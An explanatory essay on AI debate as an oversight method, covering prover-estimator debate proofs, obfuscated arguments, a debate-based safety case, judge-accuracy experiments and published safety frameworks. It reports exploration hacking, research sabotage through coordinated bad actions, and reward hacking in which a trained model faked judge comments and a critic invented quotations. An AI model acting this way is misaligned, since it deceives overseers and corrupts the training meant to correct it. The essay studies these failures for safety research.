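Where nobody can build an adequate world model, a developer could rely on human judgement instead. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. One AI system defends an answer, an equally capable one attacks it, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller AI model, decides who is right. The winner gets a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more common. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions about the judge, the training and the questions, the best way to win is to give correct answers. Experiments have begun to test some of these assumptions.

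### How a weaker judge can decide

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a long change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The system traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step that uses a library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

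*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the original theorem as showing that debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. Such a judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Many of these problems are thought to be far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

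Perfect play assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of such problems, and that the theory should start from what AI systems can learn.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can win by hiding an error. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. A quick test shows both debaters that x is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, her opponent would have to factor x, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

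If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one that contains no factor. She can then divide that range into ten more. After six rounds there are a million pieces, of which perhaps only one or two are false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It also arose in experiments with human debaters, which Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. Whoever wrote the program would have to document how every part of it works. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that the debaters then need only polynomial time and the judge answers few questions. But the debaters can no longer save work by examining only a small part of the argument.

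### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the step-by-step narrowing but change the critic's job. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into q subclaims, with a fixed rule for working out the main answer from theirs.
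3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

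Alice's reward in round k, where k counts down to 0, is

rᵏ × a × (result − p)

Here p is Bob's earlier probability, and the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The value of a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high", and 0 otherwise. Bob receives the opposite amount. The factor r is less than 1, so later rounds count for more.

In the example of the prime, Bob knows that x is not prime, so he gives that claim a probability of 0. Suppose only one of the ten ranges contains a factor. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which fits his first estimate. If Alice picks a range, his probability that it contains no factor is 90%. Suppose she says this is too low. Ignoring the factor r, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth:

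0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She can profit only if she knows something about where the factor is. Bob therefore defeats the argument without finding the flaw.

### What the theorem assumes about arguments

Bob could use the same method against an honest argument. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps that must all be right. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. His probability for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains little by exposing him, but together his claims imply that her conclusion is certainly false.

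To rule this out, the theorem assumes that Alice's argument is stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

P(the main answer is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

for some modest number ρ. The argument with 100 steps has ρ = 100. Arguments that combine a lot of evidence do better. If 800 of 1,200 studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it fails only when at least 200 of the 800, or a quarter, turn out to be wrong. Its ρ is therefore 4.

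The theorem also assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim she uses. If both assumptions hold and the debate has d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. If she is right only a share c of the time, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can limit her average to

c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small allowance that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. An Alice who is right 80% of the time therefore earns about a fifth less than an honest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that she will answer almost all questions correctly if training reaches an equilibrium, in which she has chosen her best strategy knowing that Bob will respond with his.

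The conditions for that conclusion are strict. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time only if each of the two assumptions fails on at most about one question in 25,000. The limit on the computing power Bob needs also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to divide 1,200 studies into small groups rather than present them all at once. These conditions are sufficient, but the protocol might also work well under weaker ones.

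When an argument is unstable, Bob can still defeat it if it is wrong, but Alice may be unable to defend it if it is right. Stability therefore affects the protocol's usefulness but not its safety, except when Alice makes an argument stable by combining votes from many independent pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on that independence, which the protocol does not check. A similar assumption of independence failed for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs.

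The current version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. According to the acknowledgements, using the proof assistant Lean exposed gaps in one author's understanding of earlier proofs. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a newer protocol and notes that earlier protocols with proofs covered only limited classes of problems.

### A safety case based on debate

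A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The goal is to show that the system will not sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The system works in an isolated data centre for about 12 hours, delivers something like a research paper, and is then reset. A second copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code.

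Their argument has four main claims. They do not grade the claims, but their discussion of the evidence supports the following division:

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training reaches good play | Open | Engineers can test whether training has levelled off, but not yet whether the models have avoided better strategies |
| Good play implies honesty | Partly proved | The theorem covers the game; judges' errors are partly testable, and the stability of real research questions is open |
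| Honesty lasts in deployment | Testable | The developer keeps training the system on its daily work and can check that this is set up correctly |
| The setting tolerates some errors | Partly testable | Tests can cover the isolation of the data centre, but experts have to judge how many bad actions would cause serious harm |

The main worry about training is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. A debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training would then level off and look finished. Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further while Alice stays fixed, to see whether he finds ways to lower her reward. They call the lack of a reliable method a major gap.

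The case for debate's honesty rests on a comparison with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and asks a judge about each one. If debate gives the same answers as that process, and the process gives true answers, then debate does too. A proof can establish that the answers match, given stability. Whether the process gives true answers depends on whether people judge well and whether careful step-by-step argument can reach the truth. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising, may be hard to defend step by step. A debater could also define one word differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one of them would not notice.

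The diagram of the argument has a box for the evidence behind each claim. Buhl and colleagues leave two boxes blank. One is for evidence that small errors do not change the answers to real research questions, and the other is for evidence that exploration hacking is the main way training could fail.

For the last claim, suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage needs ten bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is then one per run. If they occur independently, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. But a system that wants to do harm could save its bad actions for the same run. Without independence, an average of one guarantees only that ten or more occur in at most a tenth of runs.

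Buhl and colleagues accept that a system might coordinate its errors, which is partly why the data centre is reset between runs. The third and fourth claims fail where a single bad action could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

In experiments before 2025, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without this advantage, the results were mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hidden texts on 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. For each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another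 for the false one, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject.

Each person chose a statement before and after reading a debate. The researchers also tested AI judges, and the table gives results for those that had not been told what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
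| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. In a comparison condition, a single AI system argued for one statement, which could be true or false, and answered the judge's questions. People's accuracy did not improve in this condition, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

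The improvement with debate is encouraging, but this group's final accuracy was not clearly better than tossing a coin. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A larger pool, which added people who later discussed the debate in groups, reached 61.3%. People in that pool who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, so a developer could use only confident verdicts, but this would mean discarding almost three quarters of all verdicts.

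The results for people and AI models are not directly comparable because most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers. Still, the drop for Gemma is a reason for developers to be cautious about replacing human judges with small models.

### Random and systematic errors

A judge's average accuracy does not show whether the judge is good enough for training. Suppose one judge picks the wrong side at random in 30% of debates. On every kind of question, the true side still wins more often than it loses, so training favours telling the truth. Another judge is wrong in only 5% of debates, but is wrong whenever the false side cites an impressive authority. On those questions, training teaches the AI system to lie and cite authorities.

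Carro and colleagues found some signs of systematic error. They told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief, and debate strengthened whichever belief a copy held. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for copies with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for copies with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

Several judges can help if they make different mistakes. When groups of people voted, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Letting people discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy further.

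Discussion among AI judges could do harm. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of three different models, the pattern was reversed, with lone judges giving up right answers 18.7% of the time and correcting wrong ones 25.8% of the time. That reversal could be due to chance, but it was clearer in panels of seven.

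In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems out-persuade expert human debaters. This is a good reason not to let an AI system argue before a human judge unopposed, or with only a human expert opposing it. What matters in a debate between two copies of the same model is whether a false argument beats a true one when both sides are equally persuasive, and the finding does not show that it does. But if persuasive skill can outweigh the evidence in a judge's mind, the advantage of being right may be small, and training could lead the models to the questions on which it disappears.

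### What training does to the judge

A judge may do well in an experiment and still fail once a model has trained for thousands of steps to win its approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed during training. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

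In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. She soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior called reward hacking. She wrote fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of her solutions contained them. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

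In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticized each solution before the judge decided. Alice did not develop these tricks, and the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the correct answers. The gain is small, but she kept most of it as training continued, which matters because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

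However, Bob could still exploit the judge. In early trials he won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, so the researchers had to limit him to 150 words. They think that, by default, debate training probably produces a critic who exploits the judge. With a weaker judge, who could not reason at length, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

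Bob's incentives differed from those in the theorem. He got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and by late in training he rarely conceded, although he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. In prover-estimator debate, he would do best by giving accurate probabilities. Kenton and colleagues did not test that protocol, so their results neither confirm nor refute the theorem.

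The experiment also gives some evidence about exploration. Both players appeared to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, with Alice still below the level she could reach with the correct answers. In a separate test, Bob learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers trained him on the true labels, but he learned only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. Training can therefore level off before the players fully use their abilities, even if neither is deliberately holding back.

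Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her best accuracy was about the same as before. They describe this as a mild test, because a model that had learned a harmful goal in earlier training might be harder to correct than one merely told to misbehave. Mathematics is also a favourable subject, since every problem has a definite answer.

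### What AI developers publish

The seL4 developers publish a list of assumptions that anyone can check. AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to identify and control severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

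They scored written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has promised. Several of the gaps they found would still make it hard for outsiders to examine a company's assumptions. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. An assumption that risk will stay below such a threshold is not falsifiable by the standard of Li and colleagues. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, which might reveal assumptions they had left out.

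In May, after this assessment, OpenAI (2026) published a further document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The law may also discourage precision, because a company that states exactly what it assumes and promises gives a regulator more to hold against it. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

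Safety cases are a more natural place to list assumptions, because they have to connect each claim to evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence, alongside tests, expert opinion and operational data. They also point out that many applications use a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. A safety case for such an application assumes that the model hasn't changed since the application's developers tested it.

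*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases because developers write them after building a system, to justify releasing it. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies less to the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which they wrote before the system existed, partly to decide what research it would need. The sketch includes blank boxes and lists objections to each claim, which makes it closer to seL4's list than a typical safety framework is. But because the system is hypothetical, the sketch contains no measured error rate for the judges and no figure for how many bad actions the company could tolerate.
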